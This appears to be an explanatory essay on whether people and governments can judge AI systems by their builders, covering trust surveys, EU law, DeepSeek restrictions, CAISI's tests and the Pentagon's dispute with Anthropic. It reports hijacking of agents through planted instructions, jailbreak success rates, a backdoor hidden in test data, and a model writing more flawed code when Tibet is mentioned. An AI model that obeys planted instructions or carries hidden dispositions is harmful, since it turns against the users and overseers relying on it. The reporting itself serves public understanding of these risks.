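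The comparison with medicines and aircraft therefore answers the first objection only in part. It shows that users needn't investigate builders if somebody competent does so for them, not that nobody needs to. Drug regulators check a company's record-keeping as well as its drugs, and American law lets them bar people from the industry if they have been convicted of certain frauds.

### Social trust as a public service

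Schneier draws the same conclusion from the same examples. He says health and safety codes let people board a plane, eat in a restaurant or buy a drug without worry, and that government exists to provide this kind of social trust, which requires no knowledge of anyone's motives. His other example is taxi driving, which used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the United States. He thinks Uber changed that by keeping both driver and passenger under constant surveillance, so that neither has to know what the other is like.

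Schneier wants laws that make companies disclose how they trained an AI system and what biases and values it has. The laws would also limit how far the system may spy on or manipulate its users, and set minimum security standards. He wants penalties large enough to make good behaviour in companies' interest. He also thinks that countries writing AI laws are wrong to regulate the AI systems instead of the people and companies behind them.

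Schneier's proposal moves the job of investigating builders from users to officials. This helps the traveller a great deal, but she now has to ask whether the officials are any good. Schneier concedes that today's governments struggle to regulate ordinary corporations. They would find it even harder to enforce a rule against hidden loyalties, because an inspector has to detect a breach before anyone can punish it.

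### Intelligently placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, puts more of the burden on whoever wants to be trusted. She thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than aim for more trust in general. That means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. For example, she might trust a teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

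To do this, people need evidence they can use. O'Neill is sceptical of transparency as a remedy, because an institution can publish a great deal without giving people anything they can assess. A safety report of several hundred pages is transparent in this sense, but the traveller will not read it. She could use a short statement that the website takes no money from hotels, with the name of an outside body that has checked. She could also use a promise to refund the difference if she finds the same room for less. O'Neill has praised shops that take back unwanted goods for making themselves vulnerable to their customers in the same way.

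Under O'Neill's account, users have much less to find out than if they had to investigate a company's values in general. But refunds work best for faults that customers notice, and short statements work only if people believe the right ones. In interviews about labels for AI systems for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, though some interviewees worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Everett, Claessens and colleagues warn in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that developers could misuse such labels to win trust they don't deserve, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are.

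A label may also change what people think of an AI without changing what they do. In an experiment with 2,610 participants, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared an unlabelled chatbot that flattered its users with the same kind of chatbot under one of three labels. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Telling them that it was sycophantic lowered their moral trust in it, meaning their belief that it was sincere and ethical, by 0.18 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small, and the labels reduced the influence of the chatbot's advice even less.

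This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect users by telling them about a system's dispositions or its builder. If directly warning people about the chatbot they are using hardly changes how far they follow it, telling them who owns the company will probably have less effect. A warning may work better when people are choosing an assistant than when they are already talking to one, but the experiment did not test that.

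### People who have no choice

Information is even less useful to people who can't choose. Schneier observes that we have no choice but to entrust ourselves to the local police, because there is no other force in town. He expects the same to be true of AI.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to help choose which claims to check for fraud, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families, some of whom had to repay sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The parents needed the money and couldn't take their claims to a different tax authority, so they would still have had to apply even if they had known who built the algorithm and why.

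The rule "don't trust an AI system unless you know its builder" is thus bad advice for such people. They can't follow it, and if things go wrong, it implies they were careless. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports a similar complaint from critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI", who say it puts responsibility on users when it belongs to developers and institutions.

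It makes more sense to put the duty of knowing the builder on whoever chose the system. A patient can't investigate the company behind the hospital's prescription checker, but the hospital can, and it can refuse to buy. A tax authority can do the same. People in Britain already seem to care about this choice. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025) describes research in which big technology companies' involvement affected how the public saw AI in government, and urges officials to make sure that public interests drive its use.

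Knowing the builder can still help people who can't choose whether to use a system. They can complain, vote or go to court, and they'll do this better if they know who profits. For that purpose, only a few journalists and lawyers need to find out.

### Bitcoin and its unknown creator

Bitcoin seems to show that people can trust a system without knowing who built it. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described the digital currency in 2008, released the software in January 2009 and withdrew from the project about two years later. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, yet people have put enormous sums into Bitcoin.

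They can do so because they don't have to take Nakamoto's word for how it works. The code is public, and thousands of computers each check every transaction against the same rules. One of these rules limits the supply. The software paid 50 new coins for each of the first 210,000 blocks, or batches of transactions, and halves the payment after every further 210,000. The total can therefore never exceed

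210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million coins

If Nakamoto came back with a version of the Bitcoin software that paid him a billion coins, the other computers would reject the coins unless their owners chose to install that version. This is true whether his intentions in 2008 were noble or greedy.

Bitcoin is a good counterexample to the strongest form of builder-based trust, which says that nobody should trust a system without knowing its maker. It is a weaker model for ordinary users, because most people who own bitcoin can't read the code and rely on others to have read it. Those readers can miss bugs. In August 2010, somebody exploited one to create more than 184 billion coins, and Nakamoto and other developers had to release a fix within hours. The creator's identity also still matters somewhat, since researchers think that he holds about a million coins and could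 disrupt the market by selling them.

Public code from an unknown contributor turned out worse in the case of XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the tool, then added a backdoor. A programmer named Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024 because logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data, which nobody expected to be able to read.

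An AI model with public weights consists almost entirely of such a file, which anyone can download but nobody can read. Bitcoin's rules also let every computer check each transaction with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the coins exist and the signature is valid. No comparable rule can decide whether a hotel was the best one for the traveller, and if one existed, she could use it instead of the assistant.

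Public weights do let many independent people test the same file, including some who want to discredit the company that made it. They also let the hospital refuse updates, though it still has to worry about what the builder wanted during training. An anonymous model with public weights might be fine for drafting letters, where the user can see whether the result is good, but someone who wanted it to handle a pharmacy's orders would have good reason to ask where it came from.

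### Whether people's trust follows the builder

All this concerns what people should do. Surveys give some idea of whether they do in fact trust AI because they trust its makers.

*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 11,259 AI users in autumn 2024. Respondents rated their trust in AI, in companies developing it (such as OpenAI and Google) and in social media giants, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Tampere University in Finland announced the study in February 2026 under the headline *Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers*.

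Average trust ratings for AI and for its developers differed by less than 0.2 points in every country. Irish users gave the lowest averages for both, at 3.01 and 2.97, and Brazilians the highest, at 4.55 and 4.59. Social media companies received lower ratings in every country. These results are consistent with trust in AI following trust in its developers, but also with the influence running the other way, or with some people giving higher ratings to everything. Cvetkovic and colleagues analysed the two kinds of trust separately and did not test whether one predicts the other.

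The word "drive" in the headline is also too strong for a survey taken at one time. Relatedness here means feeling that technology has brought one closer to other people. Users who felt this more strongly trusted AI more in all twelve countries, with standardised coefficients from 0.19 to 0.40, meaning that one standard deviation more relatedness went with that fraction of a standard deviation more trust. These users also trusted the companies more. If the feeling does cause the trust, that is rather worrying, because an assistant can make someone feel connected to her friends and still sell her an overpriced flight.

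A company's nationality seems to matter too. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in late 2025. Its report *Trust Amid Insularity* (Edelman, 2026) found that 60% of Americans trusted global companies based in the United States to do what is right, against an average of 44% for foreign ones. The figures for domestic and foreign companies were 63% and 34% in Germany and 75% and 44% in Canada, but the gap was narrower in Brazil, at 60% and 53%. These answers are about companies in general, so the preference may or may not extend to AI.

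*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) looked for the same habit among 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They rated ChatGPT and the Chinese product DeepSeek on five-point scales. For competence and reliability, DeepSeek scored 3.58 and ChatGPT 3.50, a very small effect size of 0.13 (the gap relative to the spread of the answers). For emotional trust, such as willingness to share one's worries, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18, an effect size of 0.38.

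DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT in emotional trust was only 0.09 points among participants who had relatively little trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI, but 0.43 among those who had a lot. This suggests that people extend trust from institutions to products, but doesn't prove it. The two assistants differ in many ways besides nationality, such as how well they write Chinese, and people in China need workarounds to reach ChatGPT. The sample also contained many students.

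Similarly, *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), a survey of 3,235 people in Japan and Britain, found that in both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists and other people in general were more likely to trust AI. Government and scientists did not build most of the AI systems that people use, so this looks more like trust in whoever is supposed to oversee the builders than trust in the builders themselves. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* describes an earlier study of self-driving cars, which found that trust in carmakers and their regulators affected how far people accepted the cars. But the study combined the two in one measure, so we can't tell which mattered.

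Even surveys that ask directly about AI companies can combine different judgments about them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) combines answers to several questions into one score for trust in the industry. One question is whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and another is whether the creators of an AI can control all its versions. Someone might reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

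A better test would give people identical advice from the same model, randomly labelled with different makers' names, and measure how often they followed it. None of these surveys did that. They suggest that trust in AI and trust in the institutions around it tend to go together, but they don't show how much trust in AI depends on trust in those institutions.

They also give little reason to think that people judge builders well. In Edelman's figures for eight Asia-Pacific countries, 76% of people with an "open" mindset could trust a business whose leaders differed from them in values, background or outlook, compared with 47% of people with an "insular" one. Similarity is a poor guide to honesty, and a company that wanted to exploit customers could easily pretend to be like them. So if governments and campaigners only told people to consider who built their AI, many would probably choose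 the builder who seemed most like them.

Distrust is also common. Jones (2026) reports in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* that trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points in Edelman's latest survey. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of US adults under 30 said they don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. They may still use AI, however. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

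### Laws that shift the burden

People judge builders poorly and often use systems they distrust, so there is a strong case for giving the job of judging builders to someone with legal powers. The European Union has gone furthest with general-purpose models, which companies adapt for many products. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required their providers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

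The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore obtain evidence that the traveller could never get herself. These powers also partly address Schneier's complaint about laws that regulate AI and ignore the people behind it, because the duties and fines fall on companies.

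How well a fine deters a company depends on how likely the breach is to be discovered. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could save €100 million by skimping on the risk assessments that the law requires. The largest possible fine is €300 million. If the company cares only about money and ignores the damage to its reputation, it will comply only if it thinks the chance of paying that fine is more than one in three. Missing paperwork is easy to discover, so the law should work fairly well there, but a well-hidden disposition in the model is harder to discover.

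Illinois will require audits from 2028. Unlike the threat of a fine, an audit requirement means that someone checks for problems even when nobody already suspects one. It will relieve users of having to know the builder only if the auditors also look for biases that the company intended.

Such laws also tend to focus on the companies that train powerful models. A commission scheme in the travel website's system prompt falls under consumer law instead, which can be enforced only if someone notices the scheme.

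### Whether any builder would pass

The second objection is that even if a competent regulator investigated every AI company and published what it found, none of them would come out well. OpenAI missed warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic dropped a pledge when competition made it hard to keep, and somebody at xAI could rewrite Grok's instructions to push a political message. If trust requires a builder of good character, people should apparently trust no AI system, which doesn't help them choose one.

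The usual reply is that trust comes in degrees and applies to particular tasks. O'Neill's teacher drives badly, but that doesn't make her untrustworthy in general. Everett and colleagues similarly say that anyone who asks whether people trust AI should ask "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but trust was higher for healthcare than for managing staff.

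Smaller studies also find that people draw such distinctions. Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at British universities for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025). The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for producing citations. Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 African professionals and students, mostly through contacts from workshops on trust and AI. These respondents tended to trust AI less when it used data about people.

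A simple rule shows how the same builder can be good enough for one task and not for another. Let *p* be the probability that an assistant works against its user, *b* what she gains from using it if it doesn't, and *L* what she loses if it does. Using it is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pL*, which means when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*)

If the traveller gains $50 from having an assistant book her hotel and could lose $500, she can accept any *p* below about 9%. If she runs a travel agency and having an assistant manage its accounts would save her $5,000 but could cost her $200,000, *p* must be below about 2.4%. For a bank that would gain $1 million and could lose $10 billion, it must be below 0.01%. A company whose record suggests a *p* of 5% is therefore acceptable for the hotel booking but not for the other two uses, and users can work this out without deciding whether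 it is a good company.

This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that people can keep the tasks apart. Dishonesty carries over between tasks in a way that incompetence often doesn't. A company that lies about its safety tests has given people a reason to doubt what it says about hotel commissions too. Bad behavior in a model may also spread from one task to others, as the experiments with insecure code showed. And users may start with hotels and gradually hand over their accounts without ever deciding to. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, the more often students used ChatGPT, the more they trusted it. Their confidence in its references, which they had good reason to doubt, was the best predictor of their overall trust in it.

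Tests of character don't have to require exceptional virtue. Britain's financial regulator requires senior bankers to be "fit and proper", and considers their honesty, competence and financial soundness. Many ordinary, ambitious people pass. A similar test for the people who control powerful AI systems could cover whether they have misled regulators or punished staff who reported problems, and leave out their wider philosophy. Some of them might fail, which would be a reason to replace them or to restrict what they control.

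The objection is strongest for systems that could do enormous harm. As *L* grows, the acceptable *p* falls towards zero, and no evidence about anyone's character could justify a figure that low. If a system could disable a country's power supply, even the most honest company in the industry might not be a good enough builder. To justify trusting the system, somebody would have to limit what it can do, or find evidence about the system itself that is far stronger than anything now available.

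## How governments judge AI systems by who made them

A government choosing AI systems for its ministries can find out far more about their builders than an individual can, because it has lawyers, testing laboratories and intelligence services. It also chooses for many people who have no say. In 2025, several governments barred their officials from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026, the US Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic, an American company, after the two disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model.

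### The DeepSeek restrictions

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download the weights, but many people used the free app or website, which sent their questions to the company's servers. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored the data in China.

Governments reacted within weeks. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because the company had not properly explained what it did with that data. Taiwan told its government agencies to stop using DeepSeek, citing the risk of information leaking abroad. In the first week of February, Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked them. In the United States, the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. The Czech government followed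 in July, saying that DeepSeek had to cooperate with the Chinese state, which could therefore access data on its servers.

The Italian authority objected to DeepSeek's conduct, after asking questions it could have asked any company and finding the answers inadequate. South Korea's privacy regulator later similarly found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to other companies without their consent. The Czech objection was to origin, and would have applied equally to a Chinese company with a perfect privacy record. Australia's home affairs minister called his government's approach "country-agnostic", which is hard to check from outside. Even a neutral rule against companies exposed to foreign governments' orders would apply to companies from some countries much more often than others.

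### What the American tests found

None of these reasons was about how the model itself behaved. The most detailed official evidence on that came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks.

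One set of tests concerned hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that draw an AI agent away from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

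The first two results are serious, but they are weak evidence about DeepSeek's loyalties. A model that follows hidden instructions will do so whether they come from a criminal in Chicago or a spy in Beijing, and Chinese customers run the same risk. More likely, DeepSeek put less work into resisting attacks, which is a failure of competence or care. It could fix this in a later version without changing owners. The announcement also gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, and 12 times a very small risk might still be acceptable for some uses.

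The result on narratives is closer to evidence about intentions, since Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public to follow the state's line on political subjects. It also fits the studies of models' ideology, which found that models' political answers vary partly with the maker's country. But CAISI chose which narratives to count, and NIST gives no comparable figure for misleading American narratives.

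Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion, presenting the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results can't show that a French model, or even another Chinese company's model, has the same weaknesses. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and the president's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. These ties matter, but they are no reason to disbelieve its figures. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and try to repeat the tests, which makes the figures better evidence than Lutnick's summary.

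### Europe's test for 5G suppliers

European governments had already faced this problem with 5G mobile networks, where the main worry was the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Their joint risk assessment of 2019, and the "toolbox" of measures that followed in January 2020, asked national authorities to judge each supplier's risk and keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. The central question is how likely a country outside the EU is to interfere with the supplier. The assessment lists four things that make interference easier:

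- a strong link between the supplier and that country's government;
- the country's laws, especially where it lacks legislative or democratic checks and balances, or has no security or data protection agreement with the EU;
- the way the supplier is owned;
- the country's ability to put pressure on the supplier, including through the place where it makes its equipment.

Authorities should also consider whether the supplier can keep up its deliveries, and how good its products and security practices are.

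The four criteria don't include what the supplier wants. They would count against an honest company if its government could force it to act dishonestly, so in effect they treat that government as one of the builders. Neither document named a company, but in June 2023 the European Commission said Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers.

### Whether judging by origin is a fallacy

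One objection to judging AI systems by who made them is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he was dozing and imagined a snake biting its own tail. That would be a bad reason to reject the structure, because experiments can test it regardless of how he thought of it. According to this objection, officials should likewise test DeepSeek's model and ignore which country it came from.

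The comparison works only if officials can examine everything that matters. Kekulé's structure has no hidden parts, and he could not change it after chemists had accepted it. An AI service is more like a witness whose evidence a court can't fully check, and a judge commits no fallacy by asking who is paying that witness.

Origin is therefore evidence when it bears on who can control the system. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 says that organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches, but a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an order. Suppose *d* is the probability that a supplier's government demands its help against a customer, *c* the probability that the supplier then complies, and *a* the probability that it is able to do what the government wants. Then

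*P*(the government gets its way) = *d* × *c* × *a*

If *d* is 10% and the supplier runs the service itself, so that *a* is close to 1, the risk is about 9% where suppliers comply 90% of the time. It is about 3% where they can fight the order in court and comply only 30% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a legal duty to assist increases the risk by raising *c*, whatever the people at the company would prefer.

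A Danish ministry has reason to apply the same reasoning to American suppliers, because American law can compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' communications, including data they store abroad. However, American companies can challenge such orders in court, and the Danish government may put *d* much lower for an ally.

### A foreign model on a ministry's own computers

The last term in the formula, *a*, depends on how a customer uses the system. Suppose a European ministry wants DeepSeek's model to summarise letters from the public and help its programmers. The ministry downloads the weights, checks that the file matches the published one, and runs the model on computers with no internet connection.

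| Risk | DeepSeek's own app | A copy on the ministry's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' questions reach servers in China | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek changes the model without notice | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, or its government, cuts off access | Yes | No |
| The model gives slanted answers on subjects sensitive in China | Yes | Yes |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in a letter | Yes | Yes |
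| Someone planted a disposition during training | Possible | Possible |

The local copy reduces *a* to almost nothing for any demand that Beijing makes after the download. It doesn't protect against demands made before or during training, because the results would already be in the weights. The ministry would also lose part of the protection if it connected the model to email or the web, because an agent hijacked by a hostile letter might then send files abroad without DeepSeek's help.

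In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported a disposition that survives the move. It had tested a copy of R1 that it ran itself. About 19% of the programs that R1 wrote had serious security flaws, but the figure rose to about 27% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and more plausible that it was a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. The ministry's programmers would get the flawed code whether or not DeepSeek intended it, and probably wouldn't think to test whether mentioning Tibet made a difference.

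The ministry might reasonably conclude that it can use the local copy for summaries, which officials can compare with the letters, but not for writing security software. Microsoft made a similar distinction in 2025 when it barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but offered customers a copy of R1 on its own servers. A ban on everything DeepSeek makes is simpler to enforce, but it wrongly treats the app and the weights as equally dangerous.

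### Nationality as a stand-in for intentions

Officials use a company's nationality partly because they can look up in a minute where its headquarters are, whereas finding out what its managers intend might take months and fail. Nationality is quite a good guide to legal control, since it determines which government can give the company orders.

Nationality is a much worse guide to what the company wants. The ideology studies found clear differences even between models from the same country. DeepSeek's managers may want only a foreign ministry's goodwill. Nationality also becomes harder to assign as models pass from one company to another. A product sold by a Dutch firm may run on Chinese weights that an American company has retrained, and a rule based only on the seller's nationality would allow it.

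Governments can use a developer's nationality as a starting estimate of risk and revise it as evidence comes in. A rule that excludes developers by nationality, whatever the evidence shows, may still make sense where tests are poor and the possible loss is enormous, as in a missile system. It makes much less sense for a program that summarises letters. Such a rule also gives foreign companies no reason to improve, because a Chinese company would still be excluded after fixing every weakness CAISI found.

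Belonging to the right country doesn't settle the matter either, as Anthropic discovered.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had trusted Anthropic for some time. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

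Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. It said it accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department says a private company should not limit what the military may lawfully do. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a battle. He complained that the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called to ask, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

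On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

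The US government's threat to force a supplier to change what its product could be used for should interest foreign buyers of American AI. The EU's 5G criteria cover this kind of pressure from a supplier's home government.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or see into the copies on military systems, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque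 AI model. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

Lin found that this distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair hearing. She added that the department was free to buy AI from another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority reasoned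 that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its limits through training, so a defence system that used Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

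The courts applied different laws and had different concerns. Lin considered whether Anthropic might secretly poison its model and found no reason to think it would. A supplier planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing, so Anthropic's open refusal is, if anything, evidence that it was not planning any. The government's best reply is that a company forced to accept terms it finds immoral would have a motive to cheat later. But as Lin pointed out, by that reasoning even agreeing to the terms would not have cleared Anthropic of suspicion.

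The D.C. Circuit's worry that Claude might refuse an order is more realistic. Anthropic states its values, trains its models to follow them and, on the majority's reading, had already produced models that turned down government requests. This is fairly careful reasoning about a builder, since it connects a known aim to a known way of carrying it out. But the evidence of refusals is weaker than it sounds. One known case involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited. The department could also have tested for refusals directly by asking the model to do the tasks it might refuse. Tests are much less reliable at detecting concealed sabotage, so Lin's reliance on the department's tests is open to doubt, though the same doubt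 applies to every other supplier.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that a permanent injunction blocks the designation in the California case, but the other designation remains in force and contractors must keep Claude out of the defence work it covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

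### Distrust as a punishment

A government can have good reasons for distrust that it can't prove, and courts usually allow for that in national security cases. But an official who only wants to punish a critic can claim the same distrust. The California record contains several signs that might help outsiders tell well-founded distrust from retaliation.

The department had documented no supply-chain concern about Anthropic during roughly two years of work, and Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael held a different post and was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working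 with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer and more powerful model. A government would be unlikely to seek new projects with a supplier it believed to be a saboteur, though it might keep using a risky one for a while if it had no substitute.

The breadth of the penalty is stronger evidence. If Claude might fail to engage in a weapons system, the department can keep it out of weapons systems. That worry is no reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or a company that sells boots to the army from buying it for its accounts department. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic. It argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would leave Claude in subcontractors' products. That is a fair concern, but Lin noted that existing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

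Neither sign proves what officials were thinking, and the D.C. Circuit majority saw an ordinary contract dispute. Both courts could be partly right. The department may have had a sound reason not to buy from Anthropic and then used distrust to justify going much further.

Companies have some procedural protection. In August 2026, the same appeals court considered the government's decision to label Hesai, a Chinese technology firm, a "Chinese military company". It held that, unless the matter is urgent, the government must warn a company before applying such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The department, which had declared an urgent national security interest, gave Anthropic no such warning, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted prompt notice afterwards as enough. The protection therefore depends heavily on how readily courts accept officials' claims of urgency.

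If officials can punish a supplier for its stated limits, other companies may stop stating theirs. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Keeping a promise despite the risk of such a loss would normally be good evidence of a company's priorities. But the publicity may also have won Anthropic customers, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown during the dispute. A competitor watching the case could accept every term and keep its reservations private, or decide to have none. Either way, hospitals and travellers would know less about what that company would let its AI do.
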